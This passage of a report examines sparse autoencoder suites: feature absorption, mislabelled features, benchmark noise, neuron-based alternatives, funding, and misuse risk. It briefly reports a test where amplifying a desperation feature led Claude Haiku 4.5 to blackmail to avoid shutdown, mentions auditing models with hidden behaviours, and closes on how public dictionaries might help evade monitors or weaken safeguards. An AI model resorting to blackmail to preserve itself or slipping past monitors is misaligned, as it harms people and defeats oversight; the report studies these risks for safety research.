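Feature absorption is harder to notice. It can happen when one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal". Suppose (1, 0) is the direction for mammals and (0, 1) the direction for what distinguishes pigs from other mammals. Text about cows then produces the activation (1, 0), and text about pigs produces (1, 1). The table compares two dictionaries that both reconstruct these activations exactly, where each active feature adds a penalty of 0.1.

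| Dictionary | Directions | Active on cows | Active on pigs | Loss on pigs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate concepts | mammal (1, 0), pig (0, 1) | mammal | mammal and pig | 0.2 |
| Absorbed concept | mammal (1, 0), pig (1, 1) | mammal | pig only | 0.1 |

Training favours the second dictionary because it needs one fewer feature. Its mammal feature looks right on most examples but never activates on pigs. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case, in which a feature for tokens starting with S might activate on 95 per cent of them but, for no apparent reason, not on the rest. A monitoring system built on such a feature would miss cases that the feature's label implies it would catch.

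Because different dictionaries can fit the same activations, training an SAE again may give different features. Korznikov and colleagues cite Paulo and Belrose (2025) as reporting this even for SAEs trained on the same data. How researchers prepare the data also matters. In *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, Xiao and Wilson (2026) made artificial data with known features and stretched some directions up to 100 times as much as others. Stretching loses no information, but it makes an error along the most stretched direction count 10,000 times as much as the same error along the least stretched one.

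SAEs trained on the stretched data learned directions with an average similarity of 0.506 to the true ones. When Xiao and Wilson undid the stretching, the average was 0.913. For data built in another way, undoing the stretching made the match worse. No single way of preparing the data was always best, and in a real model nobody knows which one suits the true features.

A feature in a public dictionary may therefore depend partly on how the dictionary was trained. Google's duplicate SAEs let researchers check for this, but McDougall and colleagues supply them for only one combination of dictionary size and sparsity in each group, so most users of the suite have no duplicate to compare their features with.

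### Misleading labels

Labelling models usually see the text that activates a feature, but not what the feature then does. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) gives an example from cross-layer transcoders. When a model answered "Green" to a question about the colour of grass, two active features looked almost identical. Both responded to the word "green" in computer code and directly promoted green-related words. Inhibiting one changed the answer to "Red", while inhibiting the other did nothing.

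The feature with no effect turned out to be about web colour codes. When researchers suppressed it and asked the model for the code for green, the model gave the code for blue. The feature's label was roughly correct, but it would have misled anyone who wanted to change the model's answer about grass.

Anthropic then collected ten groups of three to five lookalike features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer, and Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the features by how likely they were to do so. A score of 0 means Claude always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5. Given only the activating text, which is the standard information, Claude scored 0.457, barely better than guessing. The score improved to 0.381 when Claude also saw which later features each candidate connects to, and to 0.355 when the words each candidate promotes were added. Ten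 groups is a small sample, and Anthropic describes the work as preliminary.

The same problem arose in a safety test. Anthropic found several features related to desperation and amplified each one while Claude Haiku 4.5 faced a scenario in which it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Only one of them led to blackmail when amplified. An auditor who had chosen a different one by its label and tested only that might have concluded that desperation did not contribute to the behaviour.

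In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) studied features using the weights instead of the text that activates them. For each feature in dictionaries for Gemma 2, they calculated which words it pushes the model towards and tested whether the top ten belong together, as "freezing", "icy" and "chilled" do. On average, 24 per cent of features passed in the 2B model and 26 per cent in the 9B model. As expected, removing a feature that passed changed the score of its main word by more than removing a comparable feature that failed, in at least 88 per cent of pairs at every layer tested.

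The figure of about a quarter depends on where Liu and Deng set their thresholds. A feature that fails the test can still do something useful, such as influencing which earlier words the model attends to, but a label like "words about cold" can't describe that influence.

Goodfire had similar trouble with its Llama dictionary. Many of the most influential features were active on punctuation or on the special tokens that mark turns in a chat. Claude labelled them as features for those tokens and missed the information they carried about the conversation. Goodfire also found groups of "echo" features that respond to similar inputs. Turning up one was usually enough to cause a behaviour, but preventing it often meant suppressing several.

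### Can benchmarks identify a good dictionary?

*SAEBench* was the first broad attempt at a benchmark for comparing public dictionaries, and it became the standard. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types and scored them on eight measures. One measure, sparse probing, tests whether one or a few features are enough to classify text, for example by language or by a person's profession. Another, RAVEL, tests whether changing features can switch a model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan, while its answer for the language Parisians speak stays French.

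In one evaluation using eight measures, SAEs with a better balance between reconstruction and sparsity weren't reliably more useful. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn several nested dictionaries at once, had a slightly worse balance but scored best on five of the measures. On several tasks, methods that used no SAE beat all the SAEs.

Chanin, one of the benchmark's authors, later tested it in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) by running each of six measures five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed. Any variation in the scores was therefore noise. The table shows how far apart two SAEs' scores need to be, with one run each, before the difference means much.

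| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, five features | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, one feature | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Automatic test of labels | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 500 features | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The last two measures, which test whether deleting a few features removes one concept and leaves others alone, had worse problems than noise. With 500 features deleted at a time, scores fell as an SAE's training went on, which would mean that an untrained SAE is better than a finished one. On artificial data with known features, spurious correlation removal could also give better SAEs lower scores. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using either measure to evaluate SAEs.

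The other measures could separate very different SAEs but often failed to separate similar ones. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE from three random seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores clearly distinguished the variants, and four of those were simple measures of reconstruction. On many of the others, the variant that scored best depended on the seed.

Chanin rejects two measures on which Matryoshka SAEs had done well, which weakens part of the case for them. Their lead on absorption, sparse probing and RAVEL still supports them. For most users, then, a small difference in benchmark scores is a poor reason to prefer one public dictionary to another.

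### Simpler methods

Researchers can detect a known concept without a dictionary. They can collect examples with and without the concept and use them to train a probe, a simple classifier that works directly on the activations. This trains the probe for that specific concept, whereas an SAE learns its features without a particular concept as the target. A probe can also use any direction in the activation, including the part that an SAE fails to rebuild.

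*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a 2025 case study by Kantamneni and colleagues, compared SAEs with ordinary probes and cast doubt on whether SAEs improve on them. The study is the basis for the 113-dataset version of sparse probing, which was the most reliable measure in Chanin's audit, so the doubt doesn't come from one of the noisy measures.

*AxBench*, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, found that even simple baselines, such as asking for the behaviour in the prompt, also outperform SAEs at steering. A developer who can write the prompt therefore has little reason to search a dictionary for the right feature, though the search may still be worthwhile if the model can't be relied on to follow instructions.

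Google DeepMind's negative results on SAEs, published in March 2025, carry particular weight because the team had built Gemma Scope and had good reason to want it to succeed. SAEs did worse than plain probes at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, and the team made SAE research a lower priority. In December, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described the team's wider shift from ambitious reverse-engineering of models to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress on them.

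When Google released Gemma Scope 2 in the same month, its makers had already found a task on which SAEs did worse than a simple baseline.

### How much does training add?

Korznikov and colleagues asked whether a good score shows that an SAE has learned anything about the model. They began with artificial activations, each made of 100 numbers and built from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. As in real models, some features were far more common than others.

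In a test on artificial data, four kinds of SAE each captured 71 per cent of the variation. TopK found 43 per cent of the true features, but the other three, including the JumpReLU kind used in both of Google's suites, found only 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them common ones. The data was much simpler than a language model, so the percentages may not carry over. Still, the SAEs missed features that seldom appear, and a safety researcher may be looking for one of those.

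Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with part of each SAE frozen at, or kept close to, its random starting values. In one version, the feature directions stayed random. In another, the SAE couldn't learn which inputs should activate each feature. A "soft-frozen" version let each direction move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point had to stay at 0.8 or above, where 1 would mean no change.

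The soft-frozen SAEs did nearly as well as normal ones. They captured 79 per cent of the variation, compared with 85 per cent for normal SAEs, and scored 0.88 to their 0.90 on the automatic test of labels. On RAVEL they matched or beat the normal SAEs. Some of their features had sensible labels, such as expressions about future events and deadlines.

However, these SAEs were less random than they sound. In an activation of 2,304 numbers, two unrelated directions usually have a similarity close to 0. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point still has plenty of room to learn, because it can reach a similarity of 0.6 with a real concept (0.8² + 0.6² = 1).

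SAEs whose directions stayed random give a fairer idea of what training adds. They captured only 58 per cent of the variation and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on RAVEL, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for normal SAEs. On sparse probing with one feature, though, random directions did as well as learned ones, at 0.70 each in one comparison. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

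Training therefore does teach an SAE something, but it raises scores on common measures surprisingly little. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising how people evaluate SAEs, not SAEs in general. For someone using a public dictionary, a plausible label with a high score is weaker evidence than it appears, because a partly random dictionary can produce the same result.

### Supposed reasoning features

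Features for abstract concepts are especially easy to mislabel. Several research groups have reported finding features for reasoning, usually by comparing step-by-step answers with other text and choosing the features whose activity differs most. But step-by-step answers contain more words such as "wait" and "therefore", and a feature for one of those words would pass the same test.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, checked this in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. In each, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from other text. They then inserted a few of the words that most activated each feature into text without reasoning. This activated 45 to 90 per cent of the features, depending on the combination.

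For features that survived, a language model wrote more elaborate counterexamples, including texts without reasoning that activated the feature and paraphrases of real reasoning that kept the meaning but left the feature inactive. No feature passed all the tests in any of the 22 combinations.

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect an SAE to keep the words that go with reasoning and discard most of the other content that reasoning adds. Suppose that reasoning always adds 1 along the direction for a cue word such as "wait", plus varied content of the same total size, spread over 100 other directions at about 0.1 each. If the SAE's sparsity penalty takes 0.3 off every score, the cue keeps 0.7, while nearly all of the other scores drop to zero. By their formula, less than 0.3 per cent of the varied content survives, measured by its squared size.

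The study's definition of a reasoning feature is strict, and a model might represent reasoning through many features together, which these tests wouldn't detect. The finding still affects anyone who uses the usual method of searching a public dictionary, which is to compare two sets of texts. Requiring a feature to work across several unrelated categories, as Ferrando and colleagues did, reduces the risk.

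### What defenders of SAEs reply

One reply is that researchers have been steering with the wrong features, as Arad, Mueller and Belinkov argue in their 2025 paper *SAEs Are Good for Steering If You Select the Right Features*. This fits Liu and Deng's account of SAEs, in which a feature has one direction for reading and another for writing. A feature that recognises a concept therefore doesn't necessarily make the model talk about it. Anthropic's lookalike features are a clear example. But most public labels describe only what activates a feature, so users have to test features' effects themselves to find the right one.

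Developers can also reduce absorption during training. In a Matryoshka SAE, the first part of the dictionary has to reconstruct the activation on its own. In the example with pigs, suppose the first part contains only the mammal direction, (1, 0). If that feature is active on pigs, it reconstructs the activation (1, 1) as (1, 0), a squared error of 1. If it is inactive on pigs, the error is 2. Training therefore favors a feature that is active on all mammals, even though a later feature also covers pigs. Google used this method for Gemma Scope 2, though McDougall and colleagues still list it as an open question whether Matryoshka SAEs help with feature splitting.

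A broader reply is that most of these tests evaluate SAEs on the wrong task. A probe needs labelled examples, which people can collect only for a concept they already have in mind. An SAE can draw attention to something nobody thought to look for, and a rough or incomplete feature may be enough for that.

The argument is sound in principle, but little evidence supports it so far. Goodfire's SAE didn't much help the agent that audited the Llama models with hidden behaviours, even though that agent didn't know what to look for either.

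### Are ordinary neurons good enough?

In late 2026 several researchers questioned whether dictionaries are needed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay Goodfire published in October, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition, the original reason for training dictionaries.

Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an older image model in which almost all the neurons in the last layer seemed unreadable. Cammarata retrained it with later design improvements but the same size and data, and reports that 99 to 100 per cent of neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata also estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job if positive and negative activations are counted separately, but stresses that the number is rough and depends on what counts as one job.

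The companion study by Tigges and colleagues has more exact results, from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When they set the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in the model's experts to zero, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. Given a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy, though near misses would be a harder test. Using the descriptions, a model also wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

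Researchers elsewhere reached similar conclusions. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that tracing a computation through MLP neurons takes no more units than tracing it through SAE features. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output instead of what activates it. In their samples, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of cases or fewer.

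One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B helps the model produce "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The neuron's inputs mix religion with computer security, but its output is the same in both cases. Its existing automatic label doesn't mention "John", so neuron labels can mislead in the same way as feature labels.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested whether neurons are useful for safety. Neurons need no extra training, yet they steered models about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. They were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, and SAEs have also done badly at this task.

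*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, suggests that this may not be enough for large models. It measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9 per cent. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The model that Goodfire studied also looks less sparse when the count includes an expert that is always on, at about 18 per cent instead of 7.8.

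The largest Gemma 3 model has around 60 layers and would need more than 4,000 neurons per layer to preserve all its predictions. Google trained its transcoders for the same model to have between 10 and 150 active features per layer. These numbers aren't strictly comparable, because transcoders add errors of their own and tracing one answer takes far fewer neurons than preserving every prediction. But a computation isn't readable if a person has to follow hundreds of thousands of neurons, even if each neuron is readable. The shorter lists of features could therefore be reason enough to use dictionaries, even if Cammarata is right about single neurons.

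### How long does a suite stay useful?

A new model can make a suite outdated long before anyone settles that debate. Gemma Scope 2 covered Google's newest open models for only about four months before Gemma 4 came out.

Suites stay useful longer for research. Chanin's 2026 audit used an SAE from the first Gemma Scope, which was then almost two years old, and Liu and Deng also studied dictionaries for Gemma 2. A model's age matters less to researchers comparing methods, who benefit from using one that many others have already studied. But much of this later work examines the tools themselves rather than the safety of a widely used model.

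The form of a release also affects how long it lasts. Goodfire announced in February 2026 that it had deprecated its SAE demo and programming interface, about 17 months after launching the demo. People who relied on the hosted service lost access, but anyone who had downloaded SAE weights could still run them.

Changing research priorities at the laboratories may reduce the supply of new dictionaries. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team used to focus mainly on breaking models down into interpretable components. It now prioritises work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models for unstated bad intentions and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output reveals less.

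That makes tools for reading activations more important, but they need not be SAEs. If neurons turn out to work as well, the labels and software may remain useful for longer than the SAEs. A neuron's label remains valid for as long as people use the model because, unlike the label for an SAE feature, it doesn't depend on a particular SAE. People can also use the methods for writing and testing labels, and the websites that display them, with new models.

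## Are these releases a public good, and is enough supplied?

Published dictionary weights are close to a public good, because one person's use of the files doesn't limit anyone else's. The websites, computers and maintainers that people rely on to use them can serve only a limited number of users at once. Dictionary weights for small and mid-sized models are now fairly plentiful. Labels, software maintenance and tools for the largest models are scarcer, and fewer people have a reason to pay for them.

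### What counts as a public good?

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less of it for others and the supplier can't easily shut anyone out. A lighthouse is the usual example, since its light guides every passing ship, whether or not the owner paid. The table applies both tests to the things people need to study a model with published tools.

| Resource | Does one person's use leave less for others? | Can the supplier shut people out? |
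|---|---|---|
| Published weights, labels and activation data | No | Hardly, once others have copies |
| Open-source software | No | Hardly, once others have copies |
| An unpublished dictionary for a closed model | No | Yes |
| A hosted browser such as Neuronpedia | Yes, when it is busy | Yes |
| Computing time | Yes | Yes |
| Maintainers' time | Yes | Yes |

The weights of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) become a public good only when a laboratory decides to release them, and OpenAI did not release those of its SAE for GPT-4. An SAE is of little use without its model, so users also have to accept the model's licence. Lieberum and colleagues released the first Gemma Scope under a permissive licence, but the Gemma 2 models have a separate, custom one.

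Hosted services fail both tests for a public good. Neuronpedia limits how many requests each visitor can make, because every request occupies a graphics processor. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) presented faster software for running models and reading their activations. In one comparison, it finished a task on DeepSeek-V4-Flash about seven times as fast as a standard library. Lin expected this to let Neuronpedia raise its limits, host larger models and accept longer texts. Faster software eases the shortage, but users still compete for the same machines.

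### What does a suite cost?

Training the first Gemma Scope took over 20 per cent of the computing used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model of 2020, and about 15 per cent of that used to train Gemma 2 9B (Google DeepMind, 2024). Lieberum and colleagues saved about 22.5 petabytes of activations to disk for it. McDougall and colleagues stored about 110 petabytes for Gemma Scope 2, nearly five times as much, and trained more than a trillion parameters.

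The storage figures are so large because activations take up far more space than the text they come from. One activation from Gemma 2 9B holds 3,584 numbers at four bytes each. For 8 billion tokens, a single site in a single layer needs

8,000,000,000 × 3,584 × 4 bytes ≈ 115 terabytes

The suite covers three sites in each of the model's 42 layers.

Training a single SAE takes much less compute. With well-tuned code, Lieberum and colleagues could process a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's older TPU chips, for an SAE with about 131,000 features. At that speed, training on 8 billion tokens takes about a day. Training one such SAE for each of the 126 sites in Gemma 2 9B would take the same chips about four months, not counting repeats at other sparsity levels. This helps explain why outsiders usually publish SAEs for a single layer.

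Tools that span several layers need even more computing resources. A cross-layer transcoder needs a separate set of writing directions for each pair of layers it connects, so a model with 26 layers requires 351 sets and one with 60 requires 1,830. McDougall and colleagues used specialised code that made the computation grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers, but they still had to split the parameters across many devices. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that training cross-layer transcoders for a 9-billion-parameter model can take thousands of GPU-hours. They consider such training infeasible for the largest current models.

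### How large is one set of dictionaries?

Qwen3.5-27B is a convenient example because *Qwen-Scope* covers all 64 of its layers. Each activation holds 5,120 numbers, and *Qwen-Scope* gives each layer a dictionary 16 times as wide, with 81,920 features. The encoder and the decoder each need one number for every combination of the two:

5,120 × 81,920 = 419,430,400

2 × 419,430,400 = 838,860,800 parameters per layer

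64 × 838,860,800 = 53,687,091,200 parameters for all layers

One set of SAEs has about 54 billion parameters, twice as many as the model it is used to study. The offsets account for only about 87,000 of these per layer. The Qwen Team released two sets, one with 50 active features per token and one with 100, for a total of about 107 billion parameters.

However, a suite of SAEs can have more parameters than its model and still take only a fraction of the computing to train, because each SAE is trained on far less data. Developers train current language models on trillions of tokens, whereas Google trained each SAE in its first suite on between 4 and 16 billion.

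### Why does it help to share one training run?

If five laboratories each want SAEs for every layer of Qwen3.5-27B and work separately, they train about 268 billion parameters in total, and each must first run billions of tokens through the model. If one laboratory trains the set and publishes it, the other four only have to download it. At two bytes per parameter, the files take up about 107 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop's drive, and each additional user adds almost nothing to the cost.

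Reusing stored activations saves money even before SAEs are published. Lieberum and colleagues found that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days was usually at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them. They could then train SAEs with different sparsity settings on the same data. A shared server read the data from disk once and passed it to several training jobs, each of which would otherwise have needed to read more than a gibibyte per second. But a team that knows its exact settings in advance, or has little disk space, may do better to generate activations as it trains.

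Finished SAEs also make it easier to build more. McDougall and colleagues adapted the SAEs for Gemma 3's base models to the chat models instead of training new ones from scratch. They also built their multi-layer tools from single-layer ones, leaving out features that duplicated one already chosen from an earlier layer. Outsiders can do this only if someone has published the original SAEs.

A shared dictionary also benefits research because laboratories can all test the same numbered feature. Two training runs can produce different features, so if five laboratories each trained their own dictionary, they couldn't easily compare their findings.

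### Why might supply fall short?

The usual problem with public goods is that whoever pays for one gets only part of the benefit. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a suite costs 100, its developer would gain 60 from it, and twenty outside groups would gain 10 each. The total benefit is 260, so the suite is well worth making. But the developer would lose 40 by making it, and no outside group would pay 100 to gain 10. Each group would also prefer to wait for another to pay.

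This account doesn't fit every release. The Qwen Team used its SAEs to improve its own models, so it may have gained more than their full cost before anyone else downloaded them. Publishing files that already exist costs little. When a developer needs the tools itself, outsiders can get them almost as a by-product, but the tools are designed for the developer's needs. *Qwen-Scope* has no transcoders, and most of its dictionaries were released without public labels.

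Labels cost less to produce than weights, though the price depends on how carefully they are written. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) measured the cost of labelling a feature in one attempt. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a slower method, in which a language model proposes a label, writes texts to test it, checks whether they activate the feature, and revises the label after criticism. Four rounds took 13 calls to the model and cost 34 times as much as a single attempt. The table applies these prices to the 5,242,880 features in one set of SAEs for Qwen3.5-27B.

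| Labelling method | Cost per feature | Cost for the whole set |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, GPT-4o mini | about $0.0002 | about $1,000 |
| One attempt, GPT-4o | about $0.003 | about $16,000 |
| Four rounds of revision, GPT-4o mini | $0.006 | about $31,000 |
| Four rounds of revision, a frontier model | under $0.13 | under $682,000 |

A university group could afford the first three. The prices leave out the computing needed to find the texts that activate each feature, which someone else may have to fund. Google paid for the SAEs in the first Gemma Scope, but funding this computing fell to Decode Research, which runs Neuronpedia. In *Decode Research compute for generating dashboards*, an application on the charitable funding site Manifund, Decode requested money to produce 40 million labelled feature pages, which help make the SAEs readable. It had finished about a fifth of them and had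 no other funds set aside for the work.

Maintenance attracts even less money, because it produces nothing new to announce. TransformerLens, a widely used library for studying models' internals, previously rebuilt each new type of model in its own code. Support for new models fell behind, and requests piled up. Version 3.0 works with the original model code instead, which should make new models easier to add. Callum McDougall, who led the work on Gemma Scope 2, described running such libraries as "a neglected and difficult task" on *TransformerLens Bridge Funding*, a Manifund page seeking donations to keep the project going.

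Preparing software for open release takes work. Lin (2025) reports in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that the Neuronpedia team put most major changes on hold for two months to prepare its code. One aim was to let researchers add features themselves, since every collaboration had depended on the time of Neuronpedia's few engineers.

Each new generation of models also needs a new suite. If developers stop making suites because their own teams have moved on to other methods, outsiders will have to fund the next ones or do without.

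None of this proves that developers should train more complete suites. If the benefit per group were 2 rather than the invented 10, the suite would be worth exactly what it cost. The real benefit is uncertain because simpler methods have often done as well as SAEs. Barez and colleagues recommend that, before investing heavily in interpretability, funders estimate how much safety the same money would buy elsewhere. They mention behavioural safeguards and safety training as alternatives that may bring quicker results. The shortage is easier to demonstrate for labels and upkeep, where a modest sum makes existing weights more useful.

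### What are the drawbacks of free tools?

Free tools influence which models people study. They did so in Cywiński and colleagues' work on secrets, and many studies that test SAEs use Gemma 2. Each choice is sensible, since a researcher with a small budget can start at once and compare results with earlier work. But together these choices leave researchers knowing a great deal about a few models and little about the others that people use.

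Research was already concentrated on weak models before these suites appeared. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) examined 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6 per cent studied no model that scored above 40 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gets 25 per cent. More capable open models were available by then, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues think researchers did not use them partly because large models are hard to run. A model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of graphics memory to run.

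Given those figures, a suite for Gemma 3 27B may lead researchers to study a more capable model than they would otherwise have chosen. The survey is too old to show whether this has happened.

Researchers who use the same tool also inherit its mistakes. If the mammal feature in a popular dictionary misses pigs, ten papers that use it will all contain the same error, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Ten separately trained dictionaries would probably disagree somewhere, which would alert someone to the fault.

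The same risk applies to software. Lin's team checked the new engine against others on more than 50 models, found several incorrect outputs in the other engines, and helped to fix them. TransformerLens describes any difference between its rebuilt models and the originals as "a latent source of bugs". Researchers who used the affected versions may have unknowingly published wrong numbers. But when software is widely shared, one correction reaches everyone who updates. Neuronpedia now runs all its services on the new engine, so its plan to repeat the comparisons periodically matters more than it would for a tool with few users.

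A more serious concern is whether findings from small open models apply to the most capable ones. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) argues that the field has no clear principles for deciding when a finding about one model holds for another. As a test, Trott tracked attention heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia, a family of open models, using sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, each trained from several random starting points.

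The heads developed along very similar paths in all the models, but their positions in the network were less consistent. In larger models they appeared earlier, developed faster and reached higher peaks. A researcher could therefore expect another Pythia model to have these heads but couldn't assume where they would be. Even the largest Pythia model in the study is tiny by current standards, so the result is weak evidence about frontier systems.

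Differences in model design add to the uncertainty. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, and Barez and colleagues point out that changing an activation in one layer of such a model can change which experts later layers use. An experimenter then can't easily tell whether the output changed because of the activation itself or the different experts. Findings from Gemma 3, which doesn't route between experts, don't show how to deal with this.

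Methods may carry over between models better than individual findings do. Anthropic has used attribution graphs and natural language autoencoders on both Claude and open models, although the features differ. It is therefore safest to use a free suite to learn which techniques work and how they fail, and much riskier to use it to predict what a particular closed model contains.

### Who else could supply them?

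Volunteers and small non-profits have achieved a lot with little money. According to *Regranting in 2026*, an article arguing for small, quick grants, Neuronpedia's first funding was $2,500 in July 2023. Joseph Bloom received a separate $25,000 for six months of research, and used it to release SAELens and work with Google DeepMind on Gemma Scope. The article's examples are naturally successes, but these grants together came to $27,500, and few other investments of that size in the field can have helped as many researchers.

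Later grants were often similar in size. Manifund's *Neel Nanda*, a list of donations directed by the head of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, includes $13,000 for TransformerLens, $6,800 for SAELens and other Decode projects, and $4,000 for training open SAEs. These are single grants, not the projects' whole budgets. Neuronpedia has also thanked the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Even so, Nanda helped make Google's suites and helped choose which free tools received money, so both depended on a small group of people.

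Commercial funding is much larger. Goodfire raised $50 million from investors including Anthropic (*Announcing our $50M Series A*). It has published useful artifacts, but its investors expect a return, and it has already withdrawn one free demonstration. A company can stop supplying free tools when they no longer help its business.

Governments traditionally supply public goods, and the clearest example here is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF). The US National Science Foundation granted Northeastern University $9 million to build it, and a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois provides the computing power. Researchers can use NDIF for free to read and change the internals of large open models, including Llama 3.1 405B, without running a copy themselves.

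A researcher writes an experiment on an ordinary computer using NNsight, NDIF's companion software. It might, for example, set three neurons in layer 16 to a chosen value and record the model's next word. NNsight turns the code into a list of operations and sends it to a server where the model is already loaded. The server carries out those operations while the model runs and returns only the results the researcher asked to keep.

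In this way, many researchers can share one loaded copy of the model. On a conventional supercomputer, each would reserve machines and load the model separately, which wastes memory and time. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also compare NDIF with Petals, a network in which volunteers each run part of a model. Petals also lets users share computing resources, but it has to send activations between the volunteers' computers.

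NDIF is still not a public good in the strict sense, because its processors have limited capacity and NSF describes it as a service for US researchers. Unlike Google's suites, NDIF provides access to a model, and users still need a dictionary if they want to read the model's activations as features. The two work well together, and Neuronpedia used NNsight to run Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 70B, as Chanin and colleagues acknowledged in January 2026.

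Public money could pay for dictionaries too. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* reports that a national programme of shared AI computing has supported more than 600 research teams since 2024, including NDIF. Such a programme could train one set of SAEs for a widely used model and store the activations for other teams to reuse. Researchers would then not depend on a developer's changing priorities, but an agency that commits to a large suite risks paying for a method that researchers are about to abandon.

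Cheaper methods would reduce that risk. ICA Lens' *Independent Component Analysis for LLM activations* presents a toolkit that uses an older statistical technique to look for directions that respond strongly to particular words, topics or contexts. Its makers suggest trying it before paying for a large SAE. If such methods or ordinary neurons prove good enough, the most expensive part of a suite will no longer be necessary. People would still have to write labels, run the websites and check the software, but small grants have paid for such work before.

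## Could they help people misuse models?

Interpretability artifacts probably add little to what a malicious person can already do with an open-weight model, but nobody appears to have measured how much. They could do harm by helping people weaken a model's safeguards, making models more capable, revealing what a safety monitor detects, or making people too confident in a model that someone has inspected. The added risk seems smallest for weakening safeguards and largest for monitors that rely on a public dictionary.

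### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that the debate about open weights should concentrate on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what closed models and older technology already make possible. If a model repeats biological information that anyone can read on Wikipedia, for example, it adds nothing. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) took the same approach in its 2024 report on open weights. For an artifact, the calculation is

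marginal risk = expected harm with the weights and the artifact − expected harm with the weights alone

The second term has to include everything people can do with the weights, not only the things that resemble what the artifact does.

NTIA's *Background* chapter counts a risk as marginal only if open weights make a difference to it, it exceeds the risk from other technology, and it comes from future releases rather than weights that are already public. By the same reasoning, a new SAE for Gemma 2 is a concern only if it helps people misuse the model more than they already could with its weights, simpler tools and the thousands of SAEs already available for it.

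This way of counting can miss gradual change. One group publishes a model, another adds a dictionary, and a website adds labels and a search box. Each step may add little, but together they can turn a specialist's task into one an amateur can manage. NTIA also warns that the existence of equally unsafe models doesn't make it wise to release another. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't weigh risks against benefits and can't cover dangers nobody has thought of.

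Their framework has six steps. The table applies them to two of the possible harms from artifacts.

| Step | Weakening safeguards | Revealing a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Someone uses a dictionary to get harmful help from an open model | Someone uses a dictionary to get past a monitor built on it |
| Existing risk | High, because the weights are public | Depends on how easily people can fool the monitor by trial and error |
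| Existing defences | Few, once someone has a copy of the model | Other monitors, and limits on suspicious accounts |
| Evidence of added risk | No known measurement | No known measurement |
| Ease of defence | Low, because nobody can recall the files | Higher, because the operator can train a private monitor |
| Main assumption | Simpler methods remain at least as effective | A private monitor doesn't share the public one's blind spots |

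Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six didn't establish how much risk open models added, though that doesn't make them wrong. Researchers have studied artifacts much less than models.

### Weakening safeguards

People who have a model's weights can weaken its safeguards by changing its internals, and they could already do this before anyone published large dictionaries. A published artifact therefore adds to the risk only if it makes this easier, cheaper or more effective.

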